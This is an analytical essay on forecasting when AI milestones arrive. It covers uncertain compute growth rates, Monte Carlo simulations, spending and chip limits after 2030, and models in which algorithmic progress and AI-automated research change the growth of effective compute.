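The longest duration is 32 times the shortest, because the gap varies by a factor of 8 and the speed by a factor of 4. At a speed of 1.3 OOM a year, the three gaps would take between 0.8 and 6.2 years to close. For a gap of 3.5 OOM, the three speeds would give between 1.8 and 7 years. Uncertainty about the speed therefore matters nearly as much here as uncertainty about the gap, even though the gap is harder to estimate. Davidson's median speed is a forecast. He puts growth over the previous decade at about 1 OOM a year, then assumes slower growth in spending and faster progress in chips and algorithms once AI contributes to the research.

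### When the growth rate is uncertain

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett objected mainly to the growth rate in Cotra's forecast. She used single best guesses for its components, so her distribution of dates left out her uncertainty about growth and was too narrow. Barnett also thought her price assumption was too optimistic. He expected the price of compute to take three to four years or longer to halve, which is 0.08 to 0.10 OOM a year instead of her 0.12. He put the chance that her hardware projections were too optimistic at about 80%. With both corrections, he argued, the dates would be later and so spread out that the model would hardly narrow his earlier range of 10 to 100 years.

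The first reader to comment on the critique accepted its point about single numbers but drew the opposite conclusion, that extra uncertainty should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030 because it makes early dates more likely as well as late ones. The commenter also doubted that general price trends apply to large AI training runs, since specialized chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic could lower the price of that kind of compute faster.

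How much each end gains depends on some arithmetic that is easy to get wrong. Suppose that growth is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 OOM a year, and that the requirement is exactly 5 OOM away. The average growth rate is 1, which suggests a wait of five years. But the two possible waits are 10 years and 3.3 years, and their average is 6.7. In general:

average wait = x × average of (1/g)

When g is uncertain, the average of 1/g is always larger than 1 divided by the average of g. Here, the average of 1/g is (2 + 0.67)/2, or 1.33 years per OOM, instead of 1. The average is higher because a drop in growth from 1 to 0.5 OOMs per year adds a year to each OOM, while a rise from 1 to 1.5 removes only four months.

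With the full requirement distribution from the worked example, the results are as follows.

| Growth (OOM per year) | Enough compute by start of 2030 | Median date | Not enough by start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, certain | 21% | 2032.2 | under 1% |
| 0.5, certain | 8% | 2037.4 | 32% |
| 0.5 or 1.5, equally likely | 24% | 2032.3 | 16% |
| 0.5 or 2, equally likely | 34% | 2031.3 | 16% |

In the third row, the average growth rate is still 1 and the median hardly changes. The average wait rises from 5.3 to 7.1 years, almost entirely because of a few very late dates. The commenter is right that the probability of an early date rises, but it rises by only 3 percentage points, while the probability of a late date rises by about 16.

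The last row treats growth as uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The late end is the same as in the third row, but the probability by 2030 is 13 percentage points higher and the median is almost a year earlier. A forecaster who adds uncertainty about growth therefore also has to choose whether the range extends equally far in OOM per year or by equal factors. Past errors favour equal factors, since Cotra's long-run growth rate in OOM per year was too low by a factor of about two and a half.

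Because Cotra's error was in that direction, a wider distribution would have helped her mainly by including earlier dates. Astral Codex Ten notes that her sensitivity analysis, in which she varied her assumptions, gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median forecast. The review cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, who had also criticized the use of fixed values, as Barnett did. It suggests that a formal analysis with distributions would have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input and given more probability to very early dates. Barnett expected slower hardware progress, but chip performance per dollar has recently grown faster than Cotra assumed.

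In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, John Crox reran Davidson's model with updated inputs. He raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5x to about 12x a year, or from 0.40 to 1.08 OOM, and updated the estimate of how much research current AI can automate. The model then predicted full automation of the economy around 2030, compared with the original median of 2043. The aggressive case was 2026 and the conservative one 2035.

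### Drawing both quantities in a simulation

Two growth rates are enough to show the effect, but a real forecast needs a distribution for each component. Forecasters usually handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. Epoch AI publishes the full specification of its version. Each run draws a requirement T, along with growth rates and limits for algorithms, investment and hardware. The program then steps through the years and records the first one in which:

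A × I × F > T

A is the gain from better algorithms, I is the money available for one training run, and F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs that have crossed the threshold by then.

Epoch AI starts from the rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision, about 0.4 OOM a year with an 80% interval of 0.24 to 0.78. It multiplies this rate by a second random number, because progress toward transformative AI may be faster or slower than progress in vision. The simulation gives a median date of 2029, a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The 90th percentile is 55 years after the median, while the 10th is four years before it. Uncertainty about growth contributes to this asymmetry, as do the limits on spending and algorithmic gains, which slow growth in later years.

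The first of those dates has already passed. Removing the 10% of runs that crossed the threshold by 2025 lowers the probability of crossing it by 2030 from 57% to (57 − 10)/90 = 52% and moves the median from 2029 to about 2030.

A simulation includes only as much uncertainty about growth as its author puts in. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar ran an earlier version of Epoch AI's simulation with the same requirement distribution but with growth forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The forecasters were experts from several fields and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

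| Source of growth inputs | Yearly growth in spending | Median date | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 34% to 91% | 2036 | 70% |
| Experts | 6% to 20% | 2052 | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 6% to 11% | 2065 | 38% |

Spending growth made the largest difference to the results, followed closely by algorithmic progress. Neither tournament group's range for spending overlaps with Epoch AI's, although the tournament ranges cover 90% of the probability and Epoch AI's covers 80%. All three were too low. Training costs have been rising about 3.5x a year, which is growth of 250%, and Epoch AI has since raised its own range to between 146% and 246%. Anyone who had drawn growth rates from one of the original ranges would have included some uncertainty and still missed what happened. (The dates in the table are not the tournament participants' own. Asked directly, the superforecasters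 gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070 and the experts 16%, so they presumably rejected other parts of the model too.)

### Correlation between requirement and growth

Epoch AI's simulation draws the requirement and the growth rates separately, so a high requirement is as likely to come with fast growth as with slow growth. If the two are related, the dates change even when each distribution stays the same. For example, the requirement could be either 2 or 8 OOM and growth either 0.5 or 1.5 OOM a year, with each value equally likely.

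| How the values pair up | Possible waits (years) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Low requirement with fast growth, high with slow | 1.3, 16 | 8.7 |
| Independent | 1.3, 4, 5.3, 16 | 6.7 |
| Low requirement with slow growth, high with fast | 4, 5.3 | 4.7 |

Pairing the smallest gap with the highest speed, and the largest gap with the lowest speed, keeps only the extreme outcomes. Davidson's aggressive and conservative cases are paired this way. Swapping the speeds keeps only the moderate outcomes, which for Davidson would have been four years for the largest gap and two years for the smallest.

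There are reasons to expect either kind of relationship. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy assumes a moderate correlation between low requirements and fast growth in investment. If AI is easy to develop, it will arrive while spending is still small, and small budgets can multiply faster than large ones. The report also assumes that the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment are strongly correlated, which makes extreme growth rates more common. Davidson thinks he probably set these correlations too high and so exaggerated the extremes.

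The opposite relationship can arise when a forecaster estimates the requirement by extending the recent trend in AI abilities. If effective compute has been growing faster than they thought, each OOM has produced less improvement than they assumed, so the remaining improvement will take more OOM. The higher growth rate and the higher requirement cancel, and the date stays the same. Raising g alone would make the date too early.

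Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with Cotra's requirements and repeated them with a distribution whose median was about 5 OOM lower. If growth were constant and didn't depend on the requirement, a shift of 5 OOM would move every percentile by the same number of years. Instead, the 10th percentile for the automation of all cognitive tasks moved less than three years earlier, from 2029.6 to 2027. The median moved by almost ten years, from 2043.3 to 2033.7, and the 80th percentile by about 26 years, from 2070.3 to 2044.1. The two requirement distributions may also differ in shape, but growth in his model changes over time, and an increase of one OOM takes far longer at the late dates than at the early ones.

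## Projecting compute growth beyond 2030

Dividing a gap by a growth rate gives the right number of years only if the rate stays constant. Recent growth in compute has come mostly from budgets that double or triple every year, and no budget can grow that fast for long. For dates after about 2030, a forecaster therefore has to add up the growth year by year until the total equals the gap.

### Adding up growth year by year

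If g can differ from year to year, the OOM gained after n years are the sum of the yearly rates:

G = g(year 1) + g(year 2) + … + g(year n)

The milestone falls in the year when G reaches the requirement x. A simple version has two speeds, with growth of g₁ until a date called the bend and a slower g₂ afterward. A gap that is still open at the bend closes at:

date = bend + (x − OOM gained before the bend) / g₂

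Suppose that effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, for a total of 4 OOM, and by 0.2 OOM (1.6x) a year after that.

| Gap (OOM) | Left at the bend | Extra years at 0.2 | Date with the bend | Date at a steady 1 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | end of 2029 | end of 2029 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | end of 2035 | end of 2031 |
| 7 | 3 | 15 | end of 2045 | end of 2033 |

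The slowdown doesn't change the date for the smallest compute gap but delays the date for the largest by 12 years, which gives the distribution of dates a long tail. If fast growth lasts one more year, it covers an OOM that would otherwise take five years, so every date after the slowdown begins moves four years earlier.

### The spending cap in Cotra's model

Cotra's forecast already includes a slowdown, though a late and mild one. It assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a share she based on the cost of past megaprojects. After that, spending can grow only as fast as GDP, at 3% a year.

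US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3% growth, the cap is $243 billion in 2025 and rises from there. Spending catches up with it after t years, when:

2^(t/2) = 243 × 1.03^t

The solution is 17.3 years, so the bend comes in 2042, when a run costs about $400 billion. The table shows how the growth rate changes. The last two rows apply if the other components also reach the limits her model allows for.

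| Period | Price (OOM per year) | Spending | Algorithms | Total | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2042 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 2.4 to 2.8 |
| After the spending cap | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| Algorithms also at their ceiling | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| Price also at its limit | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 78 |

The limit on how much compute a dollar can buy hardly matters this century. Cotra capped it at 10^24 FLOP, and at her rate of improvement, compute per dollar would rise from 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025 to that cap in 2078. The limit on algorithmic progress could matter much sooner, depending on how high the forecaster sets it.

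Faster growth in spending brings the cap forward. Epoch AI's recent figure for training costs is 3.5x a year, and at that rate a $1 billion run in 2025 would reach 1% of GDP in 2029 instead of 2042. At 2.5x a year, it would do so in 2031. (The largest run of 2025 probably cost less than $1 billion, which adds up to about a year to either date.)

Growth would also slow more sharply than Cotra projected. She expected physical compute to grow by 0.27 OOM a year, with 0.15 of that coming from spending. It now grows by 0.70 OOM a year, with about 0.54 coming from spending. If spending stopped at her cap while chips kept improving at 1.49x a year, growth in physical compute would fall to 0.19 OOM a year, and an OOM would take 5.4 years instead of 1.4. If algorithmic progress also continued at 3x a year, total growth would be 0.66 OOM a year, or 1.5 years per OOM.

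### When budgets stop rising

Investors may limit spending well before it reaches 1% of GDP. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55x a year while their cost grew 2.35x. At that pace, a system costing about $25 billion in 2026 would be followed by one costing $140 billion in 2028 and another costing $770 billion in 2030. He considered the 2028 system borderline plausible and the 2030 system out of reach unless AI became far more capable in the meantime. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4x a year, so growth falls from 0.55 to 0.15 OOM a year. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase he projected for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

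A commenter on the post thought 1.4x was too low and estimated growth from chip supply instead, expecting the quantity of chips to grow 1.3x a year and their efficiency 1.2x. Nesov conceded that the largest companies would be richer by 2050 and could raise their budgets by perhaps 1.1x a year. Both calculations come to about 1.55x, or 0.19 OOM a year, and the two agreed on that average for 2028 to 2045. Nesov expected growth to be uneven over that period, with investment collapsing in the early 2030s and then growing faster from a lower base.

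Nesov estimated that if competition eliminated the profit margins of chip makers, mainly Nvidia, the cost of a training system would fall by at most 60%. That would be a one-time gain of 0.4 OOM, equal to a little under three years of growth at 1.4x a year. Another commenter argued that chip makers fund research from sales, so efficiency may also stop improving if spending on chips levels off. In that case, even an estimate of 0.15 OOM a year would be too high.

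All of this assumes that AI has not yet transformed the economy. Nesov did not particularly expect this assumption to hold, but could not rule it out. His slower rate for the 2030s and 2040s therefore applies to futures in which the milestone comes late, which is where forecasters need it.

Revenue largely determines how high budgets can go. In his conversation with Sevilla, Edelman offers the rule of thumb that investors will fund about ten times AI's current annual revenue. Under this rule, spending can keep multiplying as long as revenue does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Revenue has therefore not been the tighter limit so far.

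### Chips, power and other physical limits

Limits on chip production can slow compute growth even when funding is available. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that growth in world AI compute will fall from about 2.2x a year now to 1.25x by 2031. The main obstacle is the supply of EUV (extreme ultraviolet) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The forecast assumes that about 700 of them will exist by 2031. If half of their output from 2026 on went to AI, they could supply chips drawing 390 to 430 gigawatts (GW). The forecast puts world capacity somewhat lower, at about 370 GW in 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026.

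Growth in gigawatts has to be multiplied by the gain in computation per watt to give growth in computing power. Epoch AI found that energy efficiency rose twelvefold over about ten years, or 1.28x a year. If the forecast's growth rates are in gigawatts, as its totals are, today's 2.2x a year becomes 2.8x in computing power, close to the 2.6x that Epoch AI measures. The 1.25x forecast for 2031 becomes 1.6x, or 0.20 OOM a year.

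Chip makers can also shift capacity from phones and computers to AI, but only once. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers (the silicon discs cut into processors) in 2024 and 2025. Using the rest for AI as well would multiply AI chip output by nine, a gain of 0.96 OOM. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which Epoch AI identifies as the main bottlenecks of 2025, can't be shifted in the same way because they already go almost entirely to AI.

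Leading developers, whose compute has been growing faster than the world total, face a similar one-time limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew 4x a year and the world's grew 2.6x, a 20% share would reach 80% in early 2029. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world total, at 0.41 OOM a year instead of 0.60.

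Training runs should reach their maximum length at about the same time. Once they stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 4.8x to 3.2x a year in Epoch AI's fit, or from 0.68 to 0.51 orders of magnitude a year.

Electricity limits individual sites more than it limits the total across sites. The largest training runs already draw more than 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects about 10 GW by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants generate, though it notes that developers may not manage more than a few gigawatts by then. A run limited to 2 GW instead of 10 GW would have a fifth of the compute, or 0.70 OOM less, which is one year of growth at recent rates. Developers can avoid part of the problem by spreading a run over several data centers and by bypassing the grid with gas plants or with solar farms and batteries.

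The physics of chips should allow growth well past 2030. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least a further 50-fold improvement in hardware, or 1.7 OOM. A 50-fold improvement would take about 15 years at the long-run rate of 1.3x a year, but only about 10 years at the recent rate of 1.49x.

These estimates cover different quantities (one company's compute, the largest training run, and the world total), so a forecaster cannot subtract them all from one growth rate. For example, growth in a developer's compute combines growth in world chip production with growth in the developer's share of it.

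### Epoch AI's lead-time argument

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that investors will not risk a thousandfold increase at once, but will pay for one step, wait for the resulting models to earn money, and then decide on the next. Larger steps also take longer to complete. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, developers need very large data centers or their own power plants, which take two to three years to build. At $300 billion, they need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

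The essay condenses this into a rule that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It applies the rule to OpenAI, which had compute worth over $15 billion, growing about 2.2x a year. If that growth continued, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. According to Epoch AI, longer lead times move the date to about 2035.

The first date is easy to reproduce. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.82 OOM, and growth of 2.2x is 0.342 OOM a year, so the wait is 5.3 years from mid-2025. The second date is harder. At one year per tenfold increase, 1.82 OOM should add 1.8 years, not five. Epoch AI writes that the added years "accumulate", and there are several ways to read that:

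| Reading of the rule | Delay (years) | Trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase postpones the date by one year | 1.8 | 2032 |
| The first tenfold increase adds one year, the second adds two | 2.6 | 2033 |
| Growth slows as lead times lengthen, starting from one year | 4.9 | 2035 |
| The same, starting from two and a half years | 1.9 | 2032 |

The second reading follows Edelman's description in the conversation with Sevilla. In the third, investors multiply their stake by the same factor in every round, and each round lasts as long as the lead time. If the lead time doubles, growth in OOM per year halves. With an initial lead time of L years that rises by one year per OOM, the total wait is:

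years = x/g + x²/(2gL)

The first term is the ordinary division rule and the second is the delay. For L = 1, the delay is 1.82² / (2 × 0.342), or 4.9 years, and growth has slowed to 1.3x a year by the time the cluster reaches $1 trillion. This calculation reproduces Epoch AI's date, although Epoch AI may have obtained it differently. The calculation also conflicts with the essay's estimates of a two- to three-year lead time for a project of about $15 billion. With that lead time as the starting point, the delay is again only about two years.

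Another passage puts the increase per tenfold step at eight months, or possibly four. The longer lead times listed in the essay fit an increase of a year or slightly more, but on the simplest reading, eight months would give a delay of only 1.2 years. A delay of about two years is therefore better supported, and five years requires an extra assumption about how investors behave.

OpenAI's spending has accelerated so far. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If spending kept tripling each year, it would reach $1 trillion in 2029, or in 2030 if each tenfold increase added a year. The essay notes that lead times restrict a company's total compute before they restrict its largest training run. It estimates that a developer could keep scaling runs at 5x a year for another one to two years by giving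 training a larger share of its compute.

### A gradual slowdown

Compute growth could slow gradually. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, February 2026), compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029. The yearly growth factor then drops to 2x in 2030 and declines linearly to 1.25x in 2058.

| Year | Yearly factor | OOM per year | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
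| Until 2029 | 2.6x | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 2030 | 2x | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 2035 | 1.87x | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 2040 | 1.73x | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 2045 | 1.60x | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| 2050 | 1.46x | 0.17 | 6.0 |
| 2058 | 1.25x | 0.10 | 10.3 |

If 2.6x annual growth lasts through 2029 and the later rates then apply, physical compute will have grown from its level at the start of 2027 by 3 OOM in early 2036, 5 OOM in mid-2044 and 7 OOM in late 2056. With 2.6x growth throughout, it would reach those levels in early 2034, early 2039 and late 2043, so the slowdown causes delays of two, five and 13 years. Growth does not become slow at a single date, so a forecaster who replaced the series with two growth rates would have to choose the second according to which compute gaps matter most.

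The slowdown has little effect on Kwa's own result. He assumes that software efficiency was improving 5x a year in January 2026, or 0.70 OOM. If that rate held, the change in 2030 would lower the growth of effective compute only from 1.11 to 1.00 OOM a year. His median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032, before compute growth has slowed much further. (In his model the rate of software progress also changes, as AI takes over research and as the number of human researchers, which doubles every year until 2029, starts growing by only 10% a year.)

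Kwa's series is close to Europe 2031's forecast for the present, but by 2031 it has compute growing 1.97x a year, compared with 1.25x in Europe 2031, or about 1.6x with better energy efficiency. The two are not independent, because Kwa chose his numbers after 2030 to approximate those of the AI Futures Project, and Europe 2031 also builds on that group's work, including AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* from April 2025. The *Compute Forecast* had the world's stock of AI compute growing 2.25x a year through 2027, with 1.65x from producing more chips and 1.35x from better ones.

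### The case against an early bend

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, say it is unclear whether compute will keep growing at current rates through 2030. Epoch AI argues that it probably will in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010, and Epoch expects a similar pace until 2030, when the largest training run would use about 10^29 FLOP.

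It argues that no known obstacle is clearly large enough to stop the trend before then. The clusters required would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but AI companies' revenues would reach the same range by 2030 if they kept growing at their recent pace. Companies had already committed to the next generation of clusters, which covers growth until 2028. Builders can also work much faster than usual. xAI completed the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. The lead-time essay suggests that developers could save more time by applying for permits before securing funding.

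The supply of data is less secure. Nesov calculated that the most compute-efficient training run on a $140 billion system could require 1,400 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, while the largest disclosed datasets had about 40 trillion. *AI in 2030* agrees that human-written text may run out before 2030 but expects images, video and AI-generated text to fill the gap. A data shortage would make each additional OOM of compute less useful without changing how many FLOP a developer can afford, so a forecaster would have to count it as a higher compute requirement.

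The report's own figures imply that growth in the largest training run will almost certainly have to slow by the early 2030s unless chip production accelerates. The report estimates that a frontier training run occupies about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips while it lasts, and that the installed total grows 2.3x a year. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, the share used by one run roughly doubles annually. It would reach a quarter of the world's AI chips after 3.4 years, in early 2029, and all of them two years later. Longer runs would postpone both dates slightly, as would the apparent pause since Grok 4, during which world capacity has kept growing.

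Sevilla and Edelman also expect growth to slow. Both thought in 2025 that someone would complete a run of 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. Sevilla then guessed that the largest run might grow another 100-fold by 2034. That is 2 OOM in about four years, or 0.5 OOM a year, compared with 0.70 now. This slowdown is much milder than Nesov's.

### What 2026 investment plans imply

The latest spending forecasts make a slowdown in compute growth before 2028 look unlikely. The analysis firm TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to invest $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). TrendForce forecasts a further 60% rise in 2027, up from its earlier estimate of 50%. Other forecasts cover different groups of companies but are in the same range. Gibson's *AI infrastructure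 investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026) reports one from S&P Global Ratings. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the five largest American cloud companies alone to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, and estimates that they will need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even.

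Spending growth is still slowing, from 106% (0.31 OOM) to 60% (0.20 OOM). With another 0.17 OOM from better price-performance, these companies would buy about 2.4 times as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026. That may be optimistic. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow by more than 90% in 2027 but the number of servers shipped to grow by only about 36%. Each new server is more powerful, but part of the difference reflects shortages and higher prices, especially for memory.

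After 2027, the size of the economy becomes relevant. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion of AI investment a year at about 3% of US GDP, so $1.5 trillion is about 4.5%. If spending kept growing by 60% a year, it would pass 10% of GDP in 2029 and approach 20% in 2030. These shares are only a rough guide, because the nine companies include Chinese ones and invest in many countries. But we can estimate roughly when growth will slow without knowing the exact limit, because at this growth rate spending would reach a limit twice as high only a year and a half later.

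Compute growth would slow more gradually than spending growth. Epoch AI points out that the world's stock of chips keeps growing for years even if annual investment stays flat. Suppose the stock's total compute has been growing 2.5x a year, and investment then stops rising while chips keep improving by 1.49x a year. If old chips stay in use, total compute still grows 1.9x in the first year, 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third. A leading developer can postpone its own slowdown further by taking a larger share of the total. Its largest training run can grow faster than both the world's compute and its own if it devotes a larger share of its compute to training.

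The evidence suggests that growth in world spending will slow between 2028 and 2030, and that growth in the size of the largest training run will slow perhaps a year or two later. After that, physical compute would probably grow by 0.15 to 0.3 OOM a year, with Sevilla's 0.5 as the optimistic end. The main exception is if AI speeds up economic growth enough to pay for larger budgets. Epoch AI considers this the only way for leading developers to keep growing their compute 4x a year once they have absorbed most of the world's supply.

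## When algorithmic progress and AI research change the growth rate

A forecaster who adds up the components of g can slow one term and leave the others alone only if the terms don't affect each other. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, often on the same kinds of chips that train the models, so a slowdown in compute may also slow algorithmic progress, which would delay the late dates in a forecast. AI systems also do a growing share of the research, which may speed it up and make those dates earlier.

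### When ideas depend on experiments

Whitfill and colleagues built a small model of the first effect. They measure capability by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In the model, the horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times the algorithmic multiplier A:

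Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

rate of increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Because ideas keep getting harder, a fixed experimental budget yields smaller and smaller percentage gains. If the budget grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate too:

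g(algorithms) = (λ/β) × g(experiments)

At current growth rates this takes months, so the model ignores the transition. It also assumes that training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute. The horizon then grows at:

g(horizon) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(compute)

The horizon lengthens by γ OOM for each OOM of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Compute growth is the only term on the right side of the equation that varies, so halving it halves the growth of the horizon.

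This version leaves out researchers and treats compute as the only limit on new ideas. In an appendix, the paper gives human labor two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because staff grow much more slowly than compute and training compute still affects the horizon directly. If the same investors pay for chips and salaries, hiring may slow along with compute, which would bring the figure back to 50%.

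A slowdown in physical compute delays milestones much more if algorithmic progress depends on compute growth. At recent rates, physical compute adds 0.70 OOM a year and algorithms add 0.48, for a total of 1.18, or ten months per OOM. Suppose growth in physical compute then falls to 0.20. If algorithms keep their pace, the total is 0.68 and an OOM takes 1.5 years. If algorithmic progress falls in proportion to compute growth, it drops to 0.48 × 0.20/0.70 = 0.14, so the total is 0.34 and an OOM takes three years. In that case, a forecaster who slows only the physical term would put a milestone that is 3 OOM away when the slowdown begins about four and a half years too early.

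### The test on two model families

The model implies that, with algorithms held fixed, the horizon should rise in a straight line with training compute when both are plotted in OOM. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They measured Llama's horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from scores on other benchmarks.

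With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope fitted to 30 data points explained 91% of the remaining variation. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same pretraining loss raised the share explained to 95%.

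The paper doesn't consider this evidence decisive, since it covers only two families and about four orders of magnitude of compute. It also tests only the link from training compute to capability. The more contested link, from experimental compute to new algorithms, rests on the assumed equation. The same data imply algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year, close to Epoch AI's 3x, but the 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

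### Delays under OpenAI's spending projection

To estimate the effect of a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that price-performance would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward.

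| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. A month is just over four weeks, so going from one-week to one-month tasks takes about two doublings, or 14 months on the old trend. In the table, this step takes two years longer, or 38 months, which implies that growth has fallen to just over a third of its former rate. AI systems reach a given task length at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so more of the growth needed for the 80% milestone happens at the slower rate.

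The delays would be longer if the largest models' shortfall below the trend line reflects a real effect. Allowing γ to decline as compute grows delays the one-week milestone by seven years instead of two. The paper calls the whole scenario primarily illustrative, and the scenario assumes that AI does not start to speed up its own development.

### When AI does the research

METR's simplified model, by Thomas Kwa, makes the opposite assumption about labor. AI takes over a growing fraction f of research tasks, and the human researchers concentrate on the rest. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, ten times as much human effort is available for each remaining one. With L for the number of researchers, C for compute and S for software efficiency (the model's term for the algorithmic multiplier), research output is:

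R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Software efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to R / S^β, so new gains get harder to find, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032 (Kwa's text gives both mid-2032 and the end of 2032). The division rule gives nearly the same answer. Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, and that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. At the middle of his ranges, 99% is 6.3 OOM above the January 2026 level. Effective compute was then growing by 1.11 OOM a year, so reaching 99% would take 5.7 years, until late 2031. The simulation's date is later because compute growth slows from 2030.

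Automation does not raise g above its starting rate in this calculation. Stepping the equations forward with every parameter at the middle of its range gives the following:

| Date | g (OOM per year) | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| January 2029 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| January 2033 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Software progress in Kwa's formula slows along with compute growth, even as AI takes over nearly all research tasks, because labor's weight, α, is only 12% to 35% of the total. With α at the middle of that range, about 0.21, multiplying the labor on each remaining task by 100 multiplies research output by only 2.6. With the weight of 0.67 that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, the same automation would multiply output by 22. How much AI can speed up progress after compute growth slows therefore depends heavily on the labor weight.

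Kwa applied the same reasoning to Anthropic in July 2026. He argued that its researchers might plausibly be producing more than twice as much as before while research and development as a whole sped up by less, because it needs compute as well as labor. Others at METR disagree with his analysis.

Some of his other assumptions are deliberately cautious. AI never automates every task, and progress on automated tasks cannot make up for slow progress on the rest. A more optimistic assumption is that enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute, and vice versa. In his sensitivity analysis, the date depends most on β and on how much effective compute each step of automation requires. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes its inputs as educated guesses. He doubts that anyone can test it against past data, because AI did little of the research before 2025. He still thinks that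 any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

### A temporary boost or a lasting one

If AI doubles research output once and then contributes no further gains, algorithmic progress doubles in speed at first. The faster pace uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth gradually returns to its old rate. The lasting effect is a one-time gain of 2^(1/β), which is 1.0 OOM at β = 0.3 and 0.3 OOM at β = 1, the two ends of Kwa's range. The growth rate g stays high only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

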